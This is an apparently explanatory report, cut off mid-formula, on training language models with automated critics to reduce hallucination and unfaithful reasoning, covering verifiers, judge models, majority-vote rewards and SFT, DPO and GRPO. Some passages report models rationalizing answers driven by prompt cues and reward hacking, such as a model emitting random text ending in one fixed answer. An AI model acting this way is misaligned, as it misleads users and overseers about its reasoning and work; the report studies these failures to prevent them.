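# Training language models on automated feedback to reduce hallucination and unfaithful reasoning

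## The errors to correct and the training loop that corrects them

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training on large collections of text sets the values of its parameters, often billions of numbers, which determine how probable each next token is. These models write fluently, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a plausible statement a *hallucination* if it is false or unsupported by the source it should rely on. Related faults appear in the reasoning that models write out before an answer. Developers can correct such outputs one at a time, or they can change the model so that it produces fewer of them. Training on automated feedback changes the model. A program, a search system or another model judges the outputs instead of a person, and the training process uses those judgements to adjust the parameters.

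### One false answer, followed through the loop

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won for his novels about alienation and surrealism. The actual winner was Jon Fosse. The description of Murakami's novels is accurate, which probably makes the wrong answer more believable.

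Suppose the model gives this answer during training, and the developer has stored the question with the correct name. One turn of the loop then runs as follows.

1. The model responds. The usual name for a model in training is the *policy*, written π(y | x): the probability of response y given prompt x. One response sampled from the policy during training is a *rollout*. Say the developer draws eight rollouts, of which five name Murakami, two name Fosse and one reads "I don't know".
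2. A *critic* judges. The word covers whatever produces the feedback. Here it is a short program that compares each rollout with the stored name and returns 1 for Fosse and 0 for anything else. This number is the *reward*, r(x, y).
3. An update changes the parameters. An algorithm shifts them so that the policy gives more probability to the Fosse responses and less to the others. Over many prompts, the aim is to raise the expected reward E[r(x, y)], the average score of a response drawn from the policy.

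The model uses the same parameters to answer every other question, so the update changes those answers too, and may make them better or worse. The reward in this example does not discourage an unsure model from guessing, because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as "Murakami".

The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) describes correction in general as having three components. A language model M maps an input x to an output ŷ. A critic model C maps the pair (x, ŷ) to feedback c, either a number or a written comment. A refine model R takes x, ŷ and c and returns a repaired output. The survey compares these components to a patient, a doctor and a treatment, respectively.

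As written, R returns a corrected text. Pan and colleagues add that some refine models instead repair M itself, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In the Nobel example, R takes the current parameters and a batch of triples (x, ŷ, c) and returns new parameters. The critic only scores answers, and no part of the loop writes a corrected one, so the update can make Fosse's name more likely only if it appears among the rollouts. If all eight rollouts had named Murakami, they would all have scored 0, and the scores would not have shown which other name to prefer. A developer in that position can train directly on the correct answer or look for a critic that gives more than a numerical score.

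### Correcting the model or correcting the output

Pan and colleagues sort methods by when the feedback acts:

- *Training-time correction* uses feedback to change the parameters before deployment.
- *Generation-time correction* uses it while the model is producing an answer. The system may sample several complete answers and keep the one the critic ranks highest, or it may score each reasoning step and continue only from the promising ones.
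- *Post-hoc correction* revises a finished output and leaves the parameters alone.

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) describes a recent post-hoc system. It splits a finished answer into individual claims, retrieves evidence for and against each, and passes the claims that fail, with the evidence, to a model that rewrites the answer. In the paper's worked example, the answer's factual precision, roughly the share of its claims that the evidence supports, rises from 0.42 to 0.93. The system does not change the model that wrote the original answer, so that model would make the same mistakes again without the critic.

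The term "self-correction" can be confusing because papers define it differently. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues apply it only to refining responses during inference, while the model is in use. The 2023 preprint of the Pan survey used it for all three timings, but the published version uses "automated correction" instead.

Training removes the need for a critic once the model is deployed, whereas *FACTCORRECTOR* has to split, search, judge and rewrite for every answer it repairs. Training can also use critics that would be useless after deployment. The program in the Nobel example needs the right name stored beforehand, and no such answer key exists for the questions users will ask.

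However, training has requirements that the other two approaches often don't. The developer must be able to change the model's weights (its parameters), which rules out most outsiders when a company keeps a model closed. Feedback must also be available during training. In the preprint, Pan and colleagues added that the feedback must be "optimizable", for instance a numerical score, but the published version omits this condition. Written comments are less directly optimizable than scores, though Pan and colleagues list several methods that fine-tune models on them.

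### Hallucination against a source and against the world

In its older sense, "hallucination" means text that departs from a document the model was given. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if the input document fails to support any part of it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an article reports that TechCorp's revenue was $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, but the summary states that TechCorp exceeded expectations. A critic can catch this error using only the article.

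Maynez and colleagues call an error *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material from the document, as the TechCorp summary does, and *extrinsic* if it adds material the document does not contain. Their annotators read summaries of 500 BBC articles and found intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were factually wrong. The rest were accurate, which makes it harder to design a reward. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never mentioned the year. A critic that checks only against the article would penalize the date, but Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they make a better and still factual summary.

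The Murakami answer is a hallucination against world knowledge. No document accompanied the question, so the answer is judged against the record of who won the prize. When a prompt does include a passage, a reply can be true of the world but wrong according to the passage, or the reverse. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt which states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is true but is an error when judged against the passage.

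They propose that any test of hallucination should state what counts as the reference, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. These choices matter at least as much in training, because the reward pushes the policy towards whichever standard the critic applies. For example, training a model hard to stick to the passage teaches it to give the Baker Street address.

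### The two faults called "unfaithful reasoning"

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It can go wrong in a way that a careful reader can see. An *unsupported step* is one that is false, contradicts the given material or does not follow from earlier steps. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, print a specimen from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Shelley, who comes from Virginia, is visiting the city with the famous market where they throw the fish, and goes home next Tuesday. Will she be near the Pacific this weekend? The model says this is unlikely, and among its grounds is that the market "could be anywhere in the world". If it could be anywhere, the conclusion does not follow. (The market is in Seattle.)

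An *unfaithful chain of thought* is reasoning text that does not reflect what actually led the model to its answer. For example, if a multiple-choice prompt mentions that the user favours option B, the model may pick B because of that remark but argue for B on its merits, without mentioning the remark. The reasoning is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models write elaborate justifications for answers determined by superficial features of the prompt. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found related behaviour on realistic prompts with no planted bias, where models leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" and contradicted themselves in justifying their answers.

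*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) precisely distinguishes two kinds of reasoning in a small case, a chain with a question e₁, one reasoning step e₂ and a solution. In perfect *stepwise* reasoning, the solution depends only on e₂, so replacing e₂ with a different step changes the solution to match. In perfect *skip-step* reasoning, the model computes the solution from e₁ and ignores e₂. If e₂ isn't replaced, both kinds of model can produce the same correct chain. A critic that only reads the text therefore can't tell them apart, because doing so requires an experiment on the model.

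The literature uses "unfaithful reasoning" for both faults. Pan and colleagues use it for a conclusion that does not follow from the reasoning before it, which is a kind of unsupported step. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) uses it for a correct final answer after a wrong or contradictory trace. *ROSCOE* uses "faithfulness" in a third sense, as a score for how closely the steps match the text of the problem.

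*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) labels both faults "unfaithful" but counts them separately. Two experts annotated more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Of the chains they judged unfaithful, about 42% looked like rationalizations of an answer already fixed, and about 58% had breaks in the reasoning. The 42% figure deserves some caution because nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning directly. The annotators relied on signs in the text, such as one-sided explanation.

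Their count of correct answers is more directly useful for training. Of 389 unfaithful chains, 185 ended in a correct answer. A critic that scored only final answers would have given all 185 full marks.

### Counting errors

Whether training reduced hallucination depends on how the developer measures it. On short-answer questions, the model can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or decline, for instance by saying "I don't know". Declining is called *abstention*, and *coverage* is the share of questions the model answers. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those the model declined.

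A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so evaluators break it into *claims*, each a single checkable statement. The hallucination rate is the number of false claims divided by the total number of claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use a related measure, factual precision, which is the number of claims that the evidence supports divided by the total. One minus factual precision is equal to or higher than the hallucination rate, because it also counts any claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes.

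Take invented results for one model on two tests:

| | 100 short questions | 10 biographies of 20 claims each |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 answers | 180 claims |
| Wrong | 25 answers | 20 claims |
| Declined | 15 questions | none |
| Hallucination rate | 25 / 100 = 25% | 20 / 200 = 10% |

The 25% and 10% error rates can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims. The lower rate makes the model look far more reliable when it writes biographies, but if each biography contains two of the 20 false claims, 100% of the biographies contain errors. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how the false claims are spread across answers.

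The two rates can also fall for different reasons. A model can lower the short-answer rate by declining more questions, and the rate reaches zero if it answers none, so it should be reported with coverage (85% here). In long answers, a model can lower the rate by adding true claims. Twenty more in each biography would halve the rate to 5% but leave all 20 falsehoods in place.

### Where the method came from

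Training on automated feedback to reduce factual errors predates today's chatbots and developed largely in text summarization. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, rewarded a summarizer when a classifier judged that its sentences followed from a human-written summary. They had to add a length factor because very short sentences scored misleadingly well. Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, worked on radiology reports, where "pneumonia is seen" and "pneumonia is not seen" share nearly all their words. Their reward was the share of clinical findings on which the generated summary agreed with the radiologist's, and it raised a factual accuracy score (F1) from 55.9 to 65.9 on reports from one hospital and from 69.3 to 75.4 at another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback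 (RLHF) was developing at the same time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained a reward model to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, then used that model to train the summarizer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the approach to general instructions, and on tasks that should draw only on the input, the resulting models hallucinated 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. *Constitutional AI* (2022) then replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's labels but kept human labels for helpfulness. Summarization work had also dropped the human-written summary from its reward by 2023, when *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* used a classifier to check each summary against the source document.

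Pan and colleagues classify RLHF as training-time correction, alongside the automated methods. The two are more alike than their names suggest, because an RLHF reward model also scores new rollouts without a person present. But the reward model is trained on human comparisons, so its scores reflect what those raters noticed and missed. From here on, this report covers the automated methods, which get their feedback from answer keys, retrieved documents, program tests or another model's judgement.

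## Choosing and testing the source of feedback

The critic in the Nobel example only had to compare each answer with a stored name. Most questions have no stored answer, so the developer needs another critic, and it must be cheap because it has to judge every rollout. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, sampled 32 rollouts for each of 16 prompts at every update, which required 512 verdicts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid people about $4 to check one model-written biography. At that price, one update on 512 biographies would cost about $2,000, and a training run can take hundreds of updates.

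Automated critics make mistakes, and the policy learns from their wrong judgments as readily as from their correct ones. Different kinds of critics tend to make different mistakes.

### Known answers and program tests

When the correct answer is known, the critic extracts the final answer from the rollout and compares it with the stored one. In mathematics, the model is usually prompted to put its answer in a marked box, and the critic reads the last box. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) uses this method. The comparison takes almost no compute, and most of the work is in writing or collecting the answer key before training starts.

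This critic often marks right answers wrong. "Jon Olav Fosse" does not exactly match "Jon Fosse", and a correct solution scores 0 if it has no readable box. In one run by Wilson and colleagues, the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20. A developer can make the comparison less strict by having a model judge the answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested its models using GPT-4.1 to judge free-text answers on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and a program to match the options chosen on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

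For code, the critic runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The usual danger here is that a wrong program passes. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list and the tests are [3, 9, 4] and [7], a program that starts with 0 as its "largest so far" passes both, but returns 0 for [−5, −2]. More tests help, but only for the cases the test writer thought of.

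Neither critic checks how the model reached its answer, so both would give the highest score to the unfaithful reasoning chains with correct answers that Shen and colleagues counted.

### Retrieving evidence

A long answer has no single string to compare, so a verifier has to look for evidence. Min and colleagues set the pattern with FActScore, which scores biographies against Wikipedia:

1. *Claim extraction.* A model splits the response into claims. Sentences would be too coarse a unit: ChatGPT's held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones.
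2. *Search.* For each claim, a retrieval system fetches passages from the knowledge source.
3. *Verdict.* A model decides whether the passages support the claim. In one case the response had the baseball player Eric Hacker as his league's Pitcher of the Year, but Wikipedia had him as Pitcher of the Week, so the claim fails.

A response's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that the source supports. The score assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions.

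Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that most writing also contains advice, opinion and other material that no source could confirm or refute. VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. It works sentence by sentence, using the whole response to replace words like "he" or "there" with names, and uses each claim as a Google query. The score also accounts for how much the answer tells the reader. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the calculation. Precision P is the share of claims that are supported. Recall R is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of correct claims expected in that domain, with a ceiling of 1. The final score is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R). An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20, where K is 24, has P = 0.90, R = 0.75 and F1 = 0.82.

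The procedure is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that an average response has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so checking it takes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verdicts, or about 100 seconds in all. Checking 512 rollouts one after another would take about 14 hours per update. Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the cost of the roughly 30,000 calls.

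Chen and colleagues made verification faster by dropping claim extraction. Before training, they searched the web once for each prompt, using a reference response as the query, and stored up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant chunks of those pages, and a single call to a verifier model (Qwen3-32B) checked whether they contradicted anything in the response. The binary retrieval-augmented reward was 1 if the verifier found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This method processed two to four times as many responses as VeriScore in the same time.

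The two designs differ in how they treat claims that the evidence doesn't mention. Claim-by-claim checking counts a claim as unsupported if the search finds nothing on it, so it penalizes claims that are true but obscure. A contradiction check accepts the same claim whether it is true or false. The difference affects many claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by the search engine Perplexity AI that their annotators had marked unsupported. Seven were marked that way largely because the relevant pages did not mention them, including a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Another three were annotators' mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia itself was wrong.

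Min and colleagues also report that their automatic version estimates a model's FActScore with an error below 2%. This is the error in the overall score, so more than 2% of the individual verdicts could be wrong. For example, if a critic rejects ten true claims and accepts ten false ones, the mistakes cancel and the score stays exact. That may be good enough for ranking models. In training, however, each verdict helps decide which responses the policy should produce more often, so both kinds of mistake do harm.

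### Judge models and rubrics

Another option is to use a language model as the judge. The developer writes a prompt containing some principles and one or more responses, and the judge returns a score or picks the better response. *Constitutional AI* got its harmlessness labels this way. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the method replaces P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x), the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x, with P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x). The quality of the feedback then depends on how close P_AI is to P_human, and on whether the differences are biased in one direction.

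Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained policies on AI labels and on human labels for summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and found comparable performance on all three. Policies trained on AI labels beat a supervised baseline even when the labeller was the same model that training started from. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual explanation for this kind of self-improvement, which is that it relies on good responses being easier to recognize than to write.

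Agreement on individual labels is less impressive. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that AI preference labels matched manual labels 78% of the time on open question answering, but were notably worse on other kinds of prompt, mainly at identifying the more helpful response. Those judges are old, and current ones are probably better, but a stronger judge does not fully remove the problem that a preference is not a fact check. A judge that perfectly imitated human raters would also share their mistakes about what is true.

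A judge without evidence can rely only on its own knowledge and how the response reads. It may reward confident wording, length, neat headings or a reference that looks real, rather than substance. The order of the responses can also matter. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to compare pairs of answers in both orders, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. On the harder test set of 94 questions, about a third of the comparisons had no consistent winner.

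A rubric narrows the judge's task from choosing the better response to marking whether a response meets each criterion the developer has listed for the prompt. If criterion j has weight w_j and mark s_j (1 if met, 0 if not), the reward can be the weighted share of criteria met, Σ w_j s_j / Σ w_j. For a question about whether it is safe to combine ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, the rubric might give 5 points for warning of bleeding, 3 for advising a call to a doctor or pharmacist and 2 for naming an alternative painkiller. A response that meets only the first two criteria would earn 0.8.

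The criteria make the verdict easier to inspect, but the rubric covers only what its writer listed. A response that meets all three criteria still earns 1.0 if it adds the false and dangerous claim that warfarin leaves the body within an hour. A rubric for factual work therefore needs a criterion on false statements, and applying that criterion again requires looking for evidence. The method also requires one judge call per response or per criterion, and a rubric for each prompt, which developers often have another model write. In a simpler version, the judge rates each response without a list of criteria. Chen and colleagues used this version as a baseline, with ratings from 0 to 10, and cited Gunjal and colleagues (2025) for the practice.

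### Trained reward models

A reward model can learn from human labels other than the preferences used in RLHF. Ma and colleagues trained one to predict which sentences are true, using questions and answers from Tencent's search engine.

Their labels distinguish the two standards that conflicted in the Baker Street example and that a retrieval critic tends to merge. A sentence is *faithful* if it agrees with the retrieved documents and *correct* if it is true. Suppose a user asks when Orwell wrote *1984*, and the retrieved document gives 1949 as the year of publication. The answer "in 1949" looks well supported, but Orwell finished the book in 1948.

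One annotator marked each sentence as faithful or not. A second annotator, free to search elsewhere, marked whether it was true and wrote a short reason. The data set contains 93,322 sentences from 8,648 answers. The reward model is *generative*, meaning that it writes its verdict as text, and it learned to follow the annotators' order: faithfulness, then reasoning, then correctness. Ma and colleagues then trained the reward model a second time, using reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only its correctness verdicts, it got worse at finding false sentences, because 87% of the sentences were true and "correct" was usually the right verdict. It improved once they added a reward for catching errors.

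They measured this with an F1 score on false sentences, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged sentences that are false) and recall (the share of false sentences that the model flags). A reward model trained on whole-answer scores reached 0.26, one trained on sentence labels alone reached 0.32, and the full method reached 0.34, which is still low. If precision and recall were equal, 0.34 would mean that the model misses about two in three false sentences and that about two in three of its flags fall on true ones.

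Training against this critic helped all the same. Ma and colleagues combined it with a second reward model for usefulness and trained a 32-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4.1 graded the results:

| Reward used in training | Fully correct answers, 94 hard questions | Fully correct answers, 100 questions from another data set |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48 | 66 |
| Usefulness only | 53 | 76 |
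| Correctness only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

Usefulness alone accounts for a good part of the gain, so the correctness critic accounts for only some of it. Used on its own, the critic also slightly lowered the average share of correct sentences on the second data set, from 0.908 to 0.895.

The main cost is labelling, followed by computing. The reinforcement learning round took about 24 hours on 128 GPUs. The characteristic error is over-optimization, where the reward model's score rises while the quality of the responses falls. This can arise because the reward model learns from one collection of responses and becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from them.

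### The model's own agreement or confidence

Some critics need no labels, documents or second model. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 responses to a question, treat the most common final answer as correct, and give a reward of 1 to responses that match it and 0 to the rest. They then train on 32 of the responses. The vote adds almost no computation, since training already involves sampling many responses.

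A related signal is the model's confidence in each token. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines it as C = −(1/k) Σ log P(j), averaged over the k most probable tokens. A high value means high certainty, because unlikely tokens contribute large terms. For k = 2, an even split between two tokens gives 0.69, while probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 1.97.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on test questions without their answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, which depends more on knowledge of science, the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, but five other models gained between one and five points.

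In the Nobel example, though, training on the majority vote would make the false answer more common. The five of eight rollouts that named Murakami would earn 1, and the two that named Fosse would earn 0. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this error, in which the model's most probable answer is wrong, from an unlucky sample. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer otherwise, five samples produce a wrong majority in 32% of cases, and 65 samples in about 5%. If it instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, more samples make a wrong majority more likely.

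Continued training on such a reward makes the problem worse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, for a single prompt, that it drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is true. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular false answer gains votes each round, and proposes using an outside tool to correct the vote.

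Shafayat and colleagues ran this kind of self-training for much longer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. Accuracy peaked at about double that of the starting model. With two of the training sets, it essentially matched the peak from training with real answers. With the third and hardest set, accuracy rose just as fast at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of what training with real answers eventually reached. It then fell sharply while the reward jumped, as the model began writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

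This is *reward hacking*, raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. The reward here is based on agreement among the model's own answers, and a model that gives one fixed answer to everything always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model after 846 steps. Asked to prepare a sugar solution, the model works out the right mass, 68.4 grams, and then gives 0 as its final answer. All its other rollouts also end in 0, so the reward is 1. Pres and colleagues argue for training models for consistency, but they too warn that degenerate outputs can satisfy a consistency measure, and would pair it with an objective that rewards helpful, specific answers.

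Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could pick without labels by how strongly the votes agreed. They also tried taking all the votes once, from the starting model, and keeping those labels fixed. This made training stable and gave results comparable to those from changing votes. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but captured far less of the update that real answers would have produced. The two results may be compatible, since Wilson and colleagues looked at the early steps of short runs and the collapse comes late.

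### Which errors do the most damage

A vote that is often wrong can still teach a model, and a reward model with an F1 of 0.34 can still improve a policy. Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation for the vote. All prompts in a batch change the same parameters, and at practical batch sizes a prompt's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. A single wrong label therefore has little effect, and the effect of many depends on whether they push the parameters in a common direction.

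If a critic flips each correct 0-or-1 reward r at random with probability ε, the expected reward is ε + (1 − 2ε)r. Training compares each response's reward with the average reward for its prompt, so the constant ε cancels and the factor (1 − 2ε) remains. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large and has the same direction.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues computed the updates that different critics would produce from the same responses to mathematics problems, and compared each with the update from the real answers. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one, and a negative value means that the update works against the real one. (Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.)

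| Critic | Wrong verdicts | Cosine with the update from real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Real answers, flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same length rule, more flips | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Reward model | not defined | 0.98 |
| Length of the response | not defined | −0.42 |

The length rule marked the longest correct responses as incorrect and the shortest incorrect responses as correct. It made as many errors as the random flips, but it removed nearly all the useful direction from the feedback.

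These measurements come from the start of training on one small model, and agreement at each step did not lead to equal outcomes. In a longer comparison, a larger model's majority-answer accuracy on held-out problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when it was trained on votes and to 84.5% when it was trained on real answers. Wilson and colleagues also expect votes to fail where many prompts share an error, as with common misconceptions. This is a serious limitation for work on hallucination, because a false belief that is widespread in the training text may appear in the answers to many questions, whereas arithmetic errors tend to differ from one another.

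A critic's random mistakes can produce a systematic bias against long answers. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 3% of true claims, independently, and rejects any response that contains a flagged claim. A wholly correct response with n claims passes with probability 0.97ⁿ, so the critic rejects about 14% of correct responses with 5 claims, 46% with 20 claims, and 70% with 40 claims. The policy can therefore raise its reward by making fewer claims, even if all of them are true. To reject no more than 5% of correct 20-claim responses, the critic could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of true claims.

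Missed errors make the problem worse. Suppose the critic catches 80% of false claims, and that out of 100 responses with 20 claims each, 10 are entirely correct and 90 contain one false claim. About 5 of the correct responses and about 10 of the others pass, so roughly two thirds of the rewarded responses contain a false claim.

The 46% figure assumes that false alarms are independent. If one missing document causes all the false alarms in a response, fewer responses fail. The figure also depends on the all-or-nothing rule, since a reward equal to the share of claims that pass would average 0.97 for a correct response of any length. A one-pass check gives a single verdict, so its error rate can't be calculated from a per-claim rate. Its mistakes may also become more frequent in longer responses, so the developer has to measure that directly.

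### Auditing the critic before training

The developer can measure these errors beforehand by comparing the critic with careful human labels. The sample should consist of responses by the model that is about to be trained, on the training prompts, because a critic that does well on another model's mistakes may miss this one's. The labellers should not see the critic's verdicts. Here are invented results for 50 responses with 20 claims each:

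| | Critic passes | Critic flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 836 | 44 | 880 |
| False claims | 48 | 72 | 120 |

The critic is right on 908 of the 1,000 claims, or 90.8%, but a critic that passed every claim would score 88%, so the separate error rates are more informative. The critic flags 5% of true claims (44 of 880) and misses 40% of false ones (48 of 120), and 38% of its flags are wrong (44 of 116). At a 5% false-alarm rate, an all-or-nothing reward would reject 64% of wholly correct 20-claim responses if the errors are independent. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is about 3.6% to 6.4%, so the share rejected could be between 52% and 73%. Claims from the same response are rarely independent, so the real uncertainty is larger, and counting how many whole responses are rejected is also worthwhile.

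Human labels contain mistakes too. In a study by Min and colleagues, two people who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which model had written the text. A measured false-alarm rate of 5% could therefore largely reflect labelling mistakes, so someone should re-examine every claim on which the critic and the labeller disagree.

The next step is to check whether the errors vary with the length, topic or style of the response. Making small edits to responses makes such patterns easier to find. Changing one date in a correct response should change the verdict, but rewriting a false response in a more confident tone should not. If the judge compares pairs of responses, swapping their order should not change which one it prefers.

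Because training compares rollouts for the same prompt, the developer should also check whether the critic can rank them. Ma and colleagues tested whether their reward model could find the worst of about four answers to each question. It succeeded 37% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing if exactly one answer is worst.

An audit before training tests the critic only on the starting model's responses, which will soon change as the model trains. Researchers can use a small labelled set to detect problems during training. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of their hardest data set, about 174 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on their other test sets was then also close to its best.

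## Turning scores into parameter updates

Once a critic has passed its audit, the developer has to decide how to use its outputs to update the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce answers that the critic accepted. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers that the critic ranked. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers during training and makes each one more or less probable according to its score.

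One example illustrates all three. Suppose a model writes four biographies of the same person, each with ten claims, and a verifier finds support for 90%, 80%, 50% and 40% of their claims, respectively. Suppose also that the verifier is right and the unsupported claims are false.

### SFT: copying the best answer

SFT minimizes this loss:

L_SFT(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, y_t is the token at position t of an accepted answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over all accepted pairs (x, y). A token that the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. Lowering the loss therefore makes the tokens of accepted answers more probable.

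Chen and colleagues, who devised the binary retrieval reward, built an SFT baseline. They sampled eight responses per prompt, scored each by the share of its claims that were correct, and trained on the best one. In the example, this method keeps the 90% answer. The model then learns the one false claim along with the nine true ones, because the score is used only to select the answer. A filter that accepted only fully supported answers would avoid this, but it would reject all four answers in the example, so the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

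### DPO: contrasting the best with the worst

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. Its loss compares a preferred answer y⁺ with a rejected answer y⁻:

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] ) ]

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that scales the comparison.

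For their DPO baseline, Chen and colleagues considered pairs of responses whose lengths differed by less than 10% and chose the pair with the largest gap in factuality. If the four biographies are about equally long, that pair is the 90% and 40% answers. Without the length limit, the policy might have learned to produce responses of a certain length rather than accurate ones.

Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the 90% answer and halves that of the 40% answer. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. It would fall by the same amount if the 90% answer became half as probable and the 40% answer an eighth as probable, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making both answers less probable, and the lost probability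 may go to answers that the critic has never scored.

DPO doesn't use the other two answers unless the developer forms more pairs. Its loss also doesn't depend on the gap between the two scores, so a pair with 90% and 80% counts as much as one with 90% and 40%. If both answers contain the same false claim, the effects of raising one answer's probability and lowering the other's roughly cancel for that claim. If only the 90% answer contains it, DPO tends to reinforce it, as SFT does.

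### GRPO: using all four answers

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL is the average of log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers sampled from the policy. It is 0 when the policy matches the starting model and grows as they move apart. The second term is therefore called a *KL penalty*, and β sets its strength.

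The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the 90% answer against the 40% answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^5, or about 148. The DPO loss comes from the same equation. Solving it for r gives the reward in terms of the two policies, and Z(x) cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

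Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) pursues the objective in repeated steps:

1. Sample a group of n answers to one prompt from the current policy, which the formula below calls π_old.
2. Have the critic score each answer, giving rewards r₁ to r_n.
3. Convert each reward into an *advantage*, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the group. The four biographies have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.206, so the 90% answer gets (0.90 − 0.65)/0.206 = +1.21.
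4. Change the parameters to increase

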